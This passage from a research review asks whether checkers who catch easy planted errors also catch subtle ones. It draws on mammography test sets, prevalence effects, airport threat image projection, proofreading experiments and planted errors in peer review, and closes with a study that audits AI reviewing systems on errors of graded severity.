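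The PERFORMS scheme works much as an easy-error audit would, except that its cases are hard. In England, researchers have data on 452 readers who each took at least five PERFORMS test sets and read at least 4,500 mammograms as first reader between 2013 and 2016. The scheme flagged 56 of them at least once. In real screening over the same period, the flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women and the others found 7.9, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Both groups recalled about the same share of women (5.5% and 5.3%), so the flagged readers were not just more reluctant to recall them. Of the women the flagged readers recalled, 14% had cancer, compared with 17% for the others.

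Readers who scored poorly on the test did worse in practice on average, but the flag was a weak guide to any one reader. More than a quarter of the flagged readers found more cancers per 1,000 women than the typical unflagged reader. The test also missed many readers with low detection rates. If the rates in both groups followed a bell curve, about 50 of the 452 readers would have found fewer than 6 cancers per 1,000 women, and the scheme would have flagged only about 12 of them.

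The link is weak partly because a reader's detection rate in practice is an imprecise measure of skill. A reader who examines 4,500 mammograms sees about 35 cancers, so chance alone gives the detection rate a standard deviation of about 1.3 per 1,000. The standard deviation among all readers was 1.55 per 1,000. For readers near the minimum volume, chance could therefore account for about 70% of the variance in detection rates. The number of cancers to find also varies between screening centres, because women's ages and other risk factors differ. Some readers with low rates were probably unlucky rather than less skilled, and a good test should not have flagged them. Extra training for flagged readers could also have narrowed the gap in detection rates between them and other readers.

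Across all 452 readers, the correlation between test and practice was 0.18 for cancers detected, 0.15 for the share of women recalled, and 0.26 for the share of recalled women who had cancer. If the test and the clinical record each had a reliability of 0.5, the 0.18 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.36, which is still modest. One reader in five declined to share data, and the results could differ if those readers were unusually weak or strong.

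Two related analyses agree. *The relationship between missed breast cancers on mammography...* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2021) compared the number of cancers that 536 first readers missed and second readers caught with the number the first readers missed on PERFORMS, and found a correlation of 0.23. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual's PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) grouped 447 readers by their detection and recall rates in practice, and used a test score that accounts for false alarms. Readers who found many cancers, whether they recalled many women or few, scored higher than readers who found few cancers and recalled many women. So readers' skill carried over to some extent between the test and practice, as well as their threshold for recalling women.

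A test set can still be useful for flagging extreme scores. A radiologist who finds none of the cancers in it needs attention, regardless of how well scores correlate with the cancers caught in practice among other radiologists.

All these comparisons are between readers, so they don't test whether a reader's catch rate in screening changes when their test score does. A flagged reader may have been weak for years. In *A comparison of breast screening performance based on a standardised test*, Michalopoulou, Pugalenthi and colleagues studied PERFORMS scores over time, including during the COVID-19 lockdown, when readers had fewer cases. A study like this would test whether the two change together if it also followed the cancers that the same readers caught and missed in screening.

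*Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (2024) comes closer, because it relates readers' test scores to how their cancer detection changed over time. But the predictor is the score itself rather than a change in it, so the result doesn't show that a reader whose score falls will go on to catch fewer cancers.

### From obvious to subtle cancers

The 2017 study allows a rough estimate of how much harder subtle cancers are to catch. From set 1 to set 2, the share of subtle cancers rose by 20 percentage points and the average catch rate fell by 8 points. If the cancers in the two sets were otherwise similar, readers caught subtle ones about 40 points less often than the ones they replaced. The same calculation for sets 3 and 4 gives a gap of 10 points. In both pairs, the set with more cancers that experts graded as subtle had the lower catch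 rate, but the estimated gaps differ widely.

Readers' errors depend on the kind of abnormality as well as its visibility. Scott, Gale and Hill (2008), in *How are false negative cases perceived by mammographers?*, analysed the errors of 506 readers in a round of PERFORMS. Readers made significantly more errors on some kinds of abnormality, including architectural distortions, where the normal pattern of the tissue is disturbed, and asymmetries between the breasts. The researchers also separated abnormalities that readers failed to notice from those they noticed but misjudged, and found that the proportion of each depended on the kind of abnormality. A test that uses only the easiest abnormalities to see could therefore miss a reader's weakness in interpretation.

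Neither Miglioretti and colleagues nor Rutter and Taplin compared each reader's catch rates on obvious and subtle cancers, so neither study shows whether readers who catch more of the obvious ones also catch more of the subtle ones. The 48 radiologists who took set 5 after one of the earlier sets come closest to allowing that comparison, since some of them had first taken an easier set. But set 5 has only three obvious cancers and five subtle ones. Most readers would probably catch all three obvious cancers, and one lucky guess would raise a reader's score on the subtle ones by 20 percentage points.

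A proper test would need perhaps 50 obvious cancers and 50 subtle ones, all read by the same radiologists. The obvious ones would still have to be hard enough for some readers to miss a few. If the readers ranked in the same order on both sets, screening programmes could use easy cases to identify weak readers. If not, they would need the challenging cases that PERFORMS uses now.

### AI readers

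Software is much easier to test on this many cancers, because an AI reader can quickly examine thousands of old mammograms with known outcomes. The sample would then be large enough to distinguish a real difference between its catch rates on obvious and subtle cancers from chance.

Several groups have started by giving AI the same tests as people. According to Radiology Business, Yan Chen's group, which also led the PERFORMS studies above, ran a commercial program from the company Lunit on two PERFORMS sets in 2022. The sets contained 70 breasts with cancer, 161 normal ones and nine with benign findings. The group compared the program's results with those of people who took the same tests between 2018 and 2021. According to AuntMinnie's *AI on par with breast radiologists for reading test cases*, the program did about as well as the radiologists. The group suggested using tests like PERFORMS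 to monitor AI readers regularly.

An equal overall score doesn't mean that the same cancers are hard for the program and the radiologists. Suppose the program and a radiologist each catch 60 of 70 cancers. The radiologist might miss ten subtle ones, while the program misses two subtle ones and eight that any radiologist would see. The security tools in the previous section also missed some bugs that ordinary fuzzing could find. The experts who chose the PERFORMS cases judged them as human readers, so software may need separate difficulty ratings.

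A program can also make a correct recall without finding the tumour. It may mark harmless tissue in a breast that has a tumour elsewhere, and a test that scores whole breasts would count this as a catch. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (2025) uses PERFORMS cases in which experts have outlined each tumour. One expert rechecked the outlines of 328 malignant lesions against the biopsy locations. With such outlines, a tester can require the program to mark the tumour itself before counting a catch.

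Scoring also affected the results for human readers. When Miglioretti and colleagues required readers to recall the correct breast, the correlation between test and practice for sets 2 and 5 fell from 0.46 to 0.35. Anyone testing paper reviewers would face the same choice, because a reviewer who complains vaguely about the statistics may get credit for catching a wrong number they never noticed.

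## How do rarity and knowing about the test change what is caught?

Radiologists who take a mammography test set know that it is a test, and cancer is many times more common in it than in their daily work. Planting errors in ordinary work also makes errors more common, and the checkers may find out that some were planted. Either change can affect the catch rate, even if the planted errors look exactly like natural ones.

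### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching displays for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a game that involves looking for illegal items missed 8% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 73% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

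Much older experiments had similar results. Ahr (1959), in *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency*, describes one in which people watched a simulated radar screen for three hours. They detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared per hour and 88% when 40 did. In another experiment, people checking dial settings caught about 81% of the errors when 1.7% of the settings were wrong, and at least 95% when 13% or more were.

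### Hidden cases in a breast clinic

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case didn't belong. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12% of the cancers on average. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the hospital were found by all six.

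The hospital test was blind, meaning that checkers couldn't tell test items from ordinary work, while the laboratory test was announced. The laboratory session therefore differed in two ways: cancers were common, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their decisions. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap to rarity, because they would expect people to try harder with real patients. That is reasonable, but people may also try harder when they know they are being scored.

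The radiologists had all agreed to take part, so they may well have expected planted cases in the clinic too. Even if they did, they missed 30% of these cases when each radiologist saw only about eight in nine months.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the 30% figure is based on 50 cancers, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. An announced test with many targets also doesn't always give a much higher catch rate. In the test by Miglioretti and colleagues, readers did about as well as the original readers had done in the clinic.

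### A higher threshold or a shorter search

One explanation of the prevalence effect is that when targets are rare, people raise their threshold for how much evidence they need before reporting one, which is usually sensible. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in this threshold, but no reliable change in the ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

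In the model with one skill, lowering the threshold by one unit raises catch rates as much as gaining one unit of ability. If planted errors lower the threshold that much, an audit could measure a 95% catch rate on easy errors for a checker whose everyday rate is 87.5%. The checker would also catch more hard errors, but only while errors seem common.

The other explanation is that people stop searching sooner. Someone who has looked at hundreds of bags without finding a weapon may spend less time on the next one. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes both changes and attributes most of the effect to the threshold. Stopping early should lower the catch rate more for hard errors than for easy ones, since a reviewer who stops after an hour has probably already seen a misspelt name in the abstract but not a contradiction between two appendices.

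The results from the breast clinic suggest that the threshold wasn't the only cause. False alarms rose from 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory. In the one-skill model, a threshold shift that raised false alarms by that much would raise the catch rate from 70% to about 78%, but the observed rate rose to 88%. A longer search could explain the rest, as could chance, because the change in false alarms was not statistically significant.

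### Why some radiology studies found no effect

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues detected no effect of prevalence among 14 readers tested at five prevalence levels. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This area depends only on how a reader ranks the cases, so it stays the same if the reader only changes how suspicious a case must look before reporting it. A reader could therefore miss many more abnormalities without any change in the area.

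Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalyzed the data and found that prevalence had affected the readers' ratings after all. Readers were more confident that an abnormality was present when abnormalities were rarer, by about the same amount for normal and abnormal cases. This looks like a threshold shift in the opposite direction from the one in Wolfe's experiments. A reader who reports every case above a fixed rating would miss a smaller share of abnormalities when they are rare.

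Feedback might account for the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold for reporting a target rises more when people learn after every decision whether they were right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more borderline items as targets when real ones became rare. If Gur's readers got no feedback, their ratings fit this pattern. Reviewers of research papers seldom learn what they missed, so rarity may affect them less than it affected Wolfe's volunteers.

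It also matters whether people experience a change in prevalence or only hear about one. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues gave 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, but led three groups to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. Health Imaging's *Radiology*, which appears to describe this experiment, reports no evidence that the expectation affected how they interpreted the images. *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* cites an experiment in which errors depended on how common targets really were, not on what people had been told, although people may not have believed what they were told. It also cites another experiment in which expectation did have an effect. Willis (2012) found that junior doctors reading X-rays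 seemed to adjust their threshold to the results of earlier cases.

On this evidence, the number of planted errors that checkers notice probably affects their threshold more than an announcement that some exist.

### Learning what to look for

A lower threshold would help with natural errors too, but planted errors may improve the search only for errors that resemble them. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a T or an O among similar letters. Each appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, much as an audit adds planted errors. When all the extra targets were Ts, for example, students caught more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the Os.

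In a later version, one letter made up 80% of the extra targets and the other 20%. The catch rate for the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the rarer letter, it went from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change that chance could explain. Eye tracking suggested that people caught the common letter more often because they looked first at shapes that resembled it.

Letters are an extreme case, because a T and an O share almost no features. In one of Wolfe's experiments, a burst of guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives. A reviewer who has seen several planted arithmetic slips may therefore get better at finding all kinds of numerical errors, but there is little reason to expect improvement on missing disclosures or misused theorems. In that case the catch rate on easy errors would rise without any change in the rate on hard ones.

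The gap may also widen because the hard errors become relatively rare. *How did I miss that?* describes a search for both specific objects, which are easier to find, and any member of a broader category. When the two kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific targets and 23% of the category targets. When specific targets made up 80% of the total, the miss rates were 5% and 37.5%. An audit that plants many easy errors in papers with a few hard natural ones creates a similar mix.

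### Finding one error and missing the next

Radiologists are less likely to report an abnormality when they have already found another one in the same image. This effect is better established than its cause. The effect is called satisfaction of search because researchers in the 1960s thought that the first find satisfied the radiologist, who then stopped looking. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. When researchers did, radiologists spent as much time on images with several abnormalities as on images with one, so they did not seem to be stopping early. But *Satisfaction of search*, an August 2026 experiment with a task modelled on medical images, found that people who missed a second target tended to have ended their search early.

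An easy error planted in real work might cause a reviewer to miss a hard natural one on the same page, because the reviewer will usually find the easy one first. This is an inference from the general pattern that finding one target makes people more likely to miss another, and the size of the effect for an easy error next to a hard one needs its own measurement. Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, inserted up to two simulated lesions into computer-generated mammograms. A tester could use this method to compare how often readers catch a hard lesion alone and beside an easy one. Neighbouring errors may affect AI reviewers differently, since a model doesn't get tired or satisfied in the way a person might.

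### Threat images at airports

Airports have planted items in live work for more than twenty years. They use threat image projection, which adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports typically do this to 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag. The screener also gets a message after missing a projected item.

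Screeners are scored on their catch rate. In the European Union, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. The screeners know about the system, but not which bags it will use.

Many of the projected images are easy to spot, and some look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected images. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images, and 34% were judged unrealistic. Some items seemed to pass through a shoe, for instance, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Among items projected into bags, those that screeners caught more often tended to look less realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect scores on projected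 images to overstate how well screeners detect real threats.

Easy images also make it hard to tell screeners apart. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, compared each screener's catch rate on even days with the rate on odd days. For 333 screeners of cabin baggage, nearly all of whom scored close to the maximum, the correlation was 0.33 after seven months. For 74 screeners of hold baggage, who saw harder images, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The hold-baggage system showed complete recorded bags, so each threat always appeared in the same bag and position, which probably also contributed to the difference.

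Buser and colleagues later analysed 1.2 million projected threats at one airport. About 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 if the average catch rate was below 90%. Since 2.9% of bags there contained a projected threat, a screener has to examine about 3,400 bags to see 100.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

Airports also run covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared 474 screeners' scores on projected threats with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and found that the scores predicted the results. This is evidence that screeners who rank higher at catching artificial items also tend to rank higher at catching real ones. It doesn't show how well the scores predict any one screener's results, since each had only two or three covert tests. An earlier study, by Mitroff and colleagues in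 2017, found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

There is weaker evidence that the catch rate on easy planted errors predicts the actual rate on hard ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, probably from covert tests in the United States. That means a catch rate as low as 5%, compared with 88% for projected threats, but the figures come from different airports, and covert testers may choose items and hiding places that are especially hard to detect. Covert tests also involve the whole checkpoint, not only the X-ray. Performance data from the American projection system are classified, so outsiders can't compare the two rates for the same screeners.

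None of these studies sorted the covert items by difficulty, so they support a link between catch rates on planted and real threats more than a link between catch rates on easy and hard ones.

### Bias in the level and in the trend

Most of these effects would make the catch rate in an easy-error audit higher than the checkers' catch rate on similar errors in ordinary work. Planting makes errors more common, which can lower the checkers' threshold for flagging one. Checkers may also learn which kinds of error to expect, recognise signs of artificial editing, or try harder because they are being scored. Satisfaction of search would not raise the catch rate on easy planted errors, but it could widen the gap by lowering the catch rate on natural errors in the same papers.

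A constant bias matters much less to an organisation that only wants to know whether checking has got worse, but a changing bias can distort the trend. If the organisation doubles the number of planted errors, its checkers may flag errors more readily, and the catch rate on easy errors can rise while their skill declines. The rate can also rise as checkers gradually become familiar with the kinds of error that are planted. If checkers know about the audit, they may make a special effort when it begins and then return to normal, and the resulting fall in the catch rate can be a false warning.

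A change in the natural errors can also shift the trend. If AI systems make fewer slips, reviewers will find less and may raise their threshold for flagging an error or stop reading sooner. If the easy catch rate then fell, that would be a correct warning, since reviewers would probably miss more of the remaining hard errors too. An AI reviewer that starts each paper with no memory of earlier ones can't adapt to their error rate, although several planted errors in one paper could still affect how it treats the rest of that paper.

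Planting few errors, at a constant rate, avoids much of the bias but yields little data. In the breast clinic, 14 radiologists saw 50 planted cancers in nine months, or fewer than four each. At that rate, it would take 18 months to show the group 100 planted cancers, but about 21 years to show each radiologist 100. An audit that plants errors this rarely could track a team's catch rate, but not an individual's.

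## Do proofreaders who catch misspellings also catch wrong words and wrong formulas?

The mammography and airport studies did not compare each person's catch rates on easy and hard errors. Proofreading experiments can, because a single page can contain many errors of both kinds. Researchers usually compare non-word errors with word errors. A reader can spot a non-word error, such as "fron", without looking at the rest of the sentence. A word error, such as "form" in place of "from", is correctly spelled, so a reader can detect it only from context.

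### Two ways of reading

Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014), in *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, tracked people's eye movements as they read single sentences, first for meaning and then for spelling errors. In one experiment, 48 people looked for non-words made by swapping two letters, such as "trcak" for "track", and caught 89% of them. In the other, 48 different people looked for wrong words, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners, and caught 81%. The people looking for wrong words also raised slightly more false alarms, on 3 to 4% of the correct sentences compared with 2%, so greater caution about reporting errors can't explain their lower catch rate. Both catch rates are probably higher than in ordinary proofreading, because a third of the sentences contained an error and the readers learned after each answer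 whether they were right.

A reader can catch a non-word just by checking whether the letters form a known word, but to catch a wrong word, the reader must work out exactly which word is on the page, recall its meaning and grammar, and judge whether it fits the sentence. People who looked for wrong words slowed more, from 304 words per minute in normal reading to 226, while those who looked for non-words slowed from 327 to 299.

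Eye movements on correct sentences suggest that the two groups also read differently. Some sentences contained a word that readers would expect, such as a gardener pulling up "weeds", and others a less expected one, such as "roses". People looking for non-words spent no more extra time on the unexpected words than they did in normal reading. For people looking for wrong words, the extra time rose from about 21 milliseconds in normal reading to 75 in proofreading, mostly because they spent longer rereading the word.

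Proofreaders who came to expect only planted misspellings might also switch to the faster way of reading and miss wrong words. But Schotter and colleagues told their readers which kind of error to look for, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would switch without being told.

### The same readers on both kinds of error

Testing whether people who catch more easy errors also catch more hard ones requires the same people to look for both. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019), a doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, reports two such experiments. Students wrote essays of about 500 words on student life. A computer program then planted 20 errors in each, ten non-words (such as "nofes" for "notes") and ten wrong words (such as "like" for "life").

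In the first experiment, each student proofread either their own essay or another student's, and those who returned a week later switched. In the second, 100 other students proofread one essay each, and half of them had studied it beforehand. The table gives the average catch rates and the correlation across students between the two rates. The intervals are calculated from the correlations and the number of students.

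| Session | Students | Non-word errors caught | Word errors caught | Correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first week | 63 | 87% | 85% | 0.19 (−0.06 to 0.42) |
| Experiment 1, second week | 48 | 91% | 81% | 0.19 (−0.10 to 0.45) |
| Experiment 2 | 100 | 88% | 83% | 0.37 (0.19 to 0.53) |

Combining the first week with experiment 2, which involved different students, gives a correlation of about 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44). Students who caught more misspellings tended to catch more wrong words, but their scores on one kind of error predicted their scores on the other poorly.

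Much of this weakness may be noise. With only ten errors of each kind, one missed error changes a student's score by ten percentage points. In the second week, non-word scores had a standard deviation of 9 points, which is about what chance would produce if every student had the same long-run catch rate of 91%. Students' scores were also unstable between the two weeks, with a correlation of 0.43 for wrong words and only 0.11 for non-words.

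If we take those two figures as the reliabilities, even a perfect link between the two skills would produce a correlation of only about 0.22 (√(0.43 × 0.11)). The observed correlation was 0.19 in both weeks, so the link could be strong. But the 0.11 comes from 48 students and could plausibly be anything from below zero to 0.38. It may also understate reliability within one session, since the students had changed essays. We can't tell from these data whether the link is strong or moderate.

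Students' first-week scores on wrong words predicted their second-week scores on non-words better (0.24) than their first-week scores on non-words did (0.11). Either chance or a ceiling effect on the non-words could explain the difference.

Time spent on the essay is not the main reason that the two catch rates are correlated. Students who spent longer tended to catch more errors of both kinds, but adjusting for time lowers the correlation from 0.19 to about 0.13 in the first week and hardly changes it in experiment 2.

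In Burgoyne's essays, students also caught about 90% of the errors in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and about 83% of those in function words, such as "of" and "or". The two rates correlated at 0.38 and 0.18 in the two weeks of experiment 1, and at 0.39 in experiment 2. This is similar to the result for non-words and wrong words, but the comparison reuses the same 20 errors, so it adds little independent evidence.

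A greater limitation is that none of these errors was hard. The students caught at least four out of five in every category, so the correlations are between catch rates on very easy errors and catch rates on fairly easy ones.

### Did different abilities matter?

In Burgoyne's experiments, reading comprehension did not significantly correlate with catching wrong words (0.08 to 0.16) or non-words (−0.09 to 0.23). If catching wrong words took a second skill, some ability should predict wrong-word catches but not non-word catches, and reading comprehension is the obvious candidate.

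Tests of reasoning predicted catch rates somewhat better. In the second week, a test in which students pick the odd one out of five groups of letters had a correlation of 0.35 with catching non-words and the same correlation with catching wrong words. Another reasoning test, on visual patterns, had a correlation of 0.32 with catching non-words but only 0.06 with catching wrong words. One would expect the opposite if the harder errors demanded more reasoning. In the first week, neither test significantly predicted catches of either kind.

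With so many abilities and so few students, some correlations will look notable by chance. The results give no good reason to think that catching the two kinds of error required different abilities, at least in simple essays by students about their own daily lives. Students already have the knowledge they need to catch a wrong word in such essays.

### When only one catch rate changes

Even if the same people do well on both kinds of error, a change in conditions can affect one catch rate without affecting the other. In Burgoyne's first week, students reading their own essay caught 89% of the wrong words, while students reading someone else's caught 80%. The two groups caught almost the same share of non-words, 88% and 87%. In experiment 2, students who had studied another person's essay caught 89% of its wrong words and those who had not caught 82%, but the difference fell just short of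 statistical significance. Both groups caught 89% of the non-words. Plausibly, knowing what the text is supposed to say helps a reader notice a word that doesn't belong but helps little with spotting a non-word.

The second week of experiment 1 showed the opposite pattern. Students reading their own week-old essay caught 87% of the non-words, while those reading someone else's caught 94%. Both groups caught wrong words at the same rate. Burgoyne had not expected this result, and made enough comparisons that a few of the differences could be due to chance. Older experiments described in the thesis found that familiarity with a text helped readers catch both kinds of error.

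Distraction is more worrying for an audit than tiredness because it can lower the catch rate on hard errors without changing the rate on easy ones. *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) reports that earlier research found that noise makes people worse at catching errors that depend on context but does not affect how well they catch errors within a single word. The tired reviewer imagined earlier missed more errors of both kinds, whereas a distracted proofreader may still look at every word and only stop checking whether the words make sense together.

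### Young and older proofreaders

Shafto's own experiment found the same pattern when comparing 24 people aged 18 to 24 with 24 people aged 64 to 79. Both groups proofread passages of about 350 words, each with eight errors in spelling, eight in grammar and eight in meaning. The meaning errors included words replaced by their opposites, such as "moon" for "sun", and swapped pairs of words, such as "smokers" and "nonsmokers".

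The participants found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. The meaning errors were therefore much harder than Burgoyne's wrong words. Older participants did about as well as young ones on spelling but significantly worse on grammar and meaning. With misspellings alone, the two groups would have looked equal. A ceiling effect can't explain their similar spelling scores, since both groups had plenty of room to differ.

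Participants had the knowledge to correct most of the errors they missed. In half of the passages, bold italic type showed where the errors were, and participants only had to correct them. They corrected about 92% of the spelling errors, 82% of the grammar errors and 76% of the meaning errors in these passages. Marking the errors helped most with meaning errors, raising the share corrected by 37 percentage points.

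Shafto attributes the age difference to attention, because grammar and meaning errors require the reader to combine several words, but did not measure attention separately. The groups also differed in other ways. The older participants had larger vocabularies and reported better spelling lessons at school, which may have offset a decline in catching spelling errors in particular. The younger participants were probably mostly Oxford undergraduates, some of whom may have known the psychology textbooks that the difficult passages came from.

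Similarly, an earlier study that Shafto cites found that older adults were as good as young ones at catching surface errors and statements that contradict general knowledge, but worse at noticing contradictions within a text, especially between non-adjacent passages. Referees of scientific papers also have to find such contradictions.

These are differences between group averages. Shafto does not report whether the people in each age group who caught more spelling errors also caught more errors in grammar or meaning. The experiment also did not follow anyone over time.

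### Hard misspellings and easy grammar errors

Misspellings can be harder to catch than grammar errors. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) gave 211 Danish high school students two texts containing 100 errors, all of types found in everyday Danish writing. The students were told to skim each text and underline any errors they noticed, with at most seven minutes per text. They caught 71% of the word-order errors, 59% of the wrong verb forms, 55% of the errors in grammatical gender and 33% of the misspellings.

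This is the reverse of Shafto's order, probably because the misspellings were different. Shafto's included letter switches such as "suonds" for "sounds", while most of the Danish ones sound like the correct word, such as *virklig* for *virkelig* ("really"). The students also caught more of the wrong verb forms that sound different from the right form (68%) than of those that sound the same (50%). A tester who plants misspellings as easy errors could end up with the hardest errors in the text.

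After reading, the students took a short, very easy grammar quiz on the same rules, scoring 16.8 out of 17 on average. They got 0.5% of the word-order questions wrong, but had missed 29% of the word-order errors in the texts. For verb forms, the figures were 1.5% and 41%. As with Shafto's marked errors, knowing a rule did not ensure that readers noticed violations of it. Anyone who used the quiz scores for level prediction would have badly overestimated the catch rates.

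Yet quiz scores did help to predict who caught more errors. Each additional point roughly doubled a student's odds of catching a word-order error or a wrong verb form, and raised the odds for gender errors by about half. A student who catches 71% of word-order errors would be expected to catch about 54% with a quiz score one point lower. This is evidence for the floor inference, since students who slipped on very easy questions also missed more errors in running text. However, the estimate depends heavily on the few students who scored well below 17, and some of them may have rushed through both tasks.

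The students who said that language errors annoyed them more also caught more of them. They may have read more attentively or had a lower threshold for marking something as an error. Overall, the students underlined less than 1% of the words that were not part of an error. Søby and colleagues compared only the averages for each kind of error, so their results don't show whether the students who caught the word-order errors also caught the misspellings.

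### Wrong formulas

A checker can often spot a mistyped number in a spreadsheet by looking only at its cell, much as a proofreader can spot a non-word without reading the rest of the sentence. A wrong formula can produce a believable number, so to catch it the checker has to work out what the cell should contain and which other cells it should use.

In 2006, Harry Howe and Mark Simkin reported an experiment in which more than 200 people searched a spreadsheet for 43 planted errors. The participants caught about two thirds of them, including 72% of the data-entry errors but only 54% of the formula errors. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, people working alone caught 63% of planted errors, and groups of three caught 83%. Dennis Galletta and colleagues had found in 1993 that even accountants and business students with spreadsheet experience missed a large share of such errors. Howe and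 Simkin's averages suggest that formula errors are harder to catch than data-entry errors, but we can't tell from them whether the people who caught the most data-entry errors also caught the most formula errors.

Salvatore Aurigemma and Panko (2010) instead used natural errors, made by people building spreadsheets. Human inspectors caught a similar share of errors to inspectors in the experiments with planted errors, so planting does not seem to have made spreadsheet errors much easier or harder for people to find on average. Two checking programs, one of them built into Excel, flagged almost none of the natural errors. Such programs look for warning signs in the sheet, such as a formula that differs from its neighbours, but cannot check whether a formula calculates what its author intended. If a tester planted only errors with those signs, a program could catch close to 100% of them and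 still miss nearly every natural error.

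## Do reviewers who catch blatant errors in research papers also catch subtle ones?

A research paper can contain every kind of error described so far, from misspellings and wrong totals to conclusions that the results don't support. If a review doesn't mention an error, the reviewer may have overlooked it or thought it too trivial to report.

### Human referees

Medical journals were testing their referees with planted errors by the 1990s. In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a paper about an invented trial of a migraine drug, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all 262 referees of an emergency medicine journal. Reviews came back from 203 referees, 199 of whom recommended what to do with the paper.

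| Recommendation | Referees | Major errors caught | Minor errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

Referees who found more major errors were, unsurprisingly, more likely to recommend rejection. Those who recommended rejection also caught about twice as many minor errors as those who recommended acceptance, so catching one kind of error seems to have gone with catching the other. The evidence is only three group averages, and it doesn't separate skill at finding errors from readiness to object, since a referee who objects to everything will also reject more papers.

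By catch rate, the minor errors were the harder ones. Referees may have noticed some of them and not bothered to write them down.

Two studies of *BMJ* referees found similar catch rates, but their main results are averages, which don't show whether the same referees caught both the major and the minor flaws. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper, and the 221 referees who reported on it mentioned two on average. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested 607 referees with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. The referees caught an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, and short training made little difference.

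In all three studies, most referees missed most of the major errors. A tester who wants errors that human referees will easily catch therefore can't just plant serious ones.

### Three levels of severity

The most detailed comparison of blatant and subtle errors uses AI reviewers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half of them in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They tested twelve reviewing systems:

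- Three AI models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), each with a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report and again with a prompt of nearly 6,000 words.
- Claude Code, which can also run programs, with the same two prompts.
- Three publicly available reviewers, one of which reviewed only the astrophysics papers.
- The researchers' own system, Skepthical, which fetches the cited papers and checks calculations with code.

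Each system reviewed an unaltered copy of every paper and three altered copies. An altered copy had four errors, one of each type, and across the three copies each type appeared once at each severity. These are some of the errors:

| Type | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A figure quoted from another paper changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | The text attributes an observed result to simulations | An upper limit becomes a lower limit |
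| Numerical | A ratio changes from 0.34 to 0.35, but only in the abstract | A run time changes from 4 to 6 minutes and no longer fits the stated speed-up | 14 galaxies become 140, but only in the abstract |
| Mathematical | A sign flips in a minor term | A sum becomes a product | An equation adds a mass to quantities that have no units |
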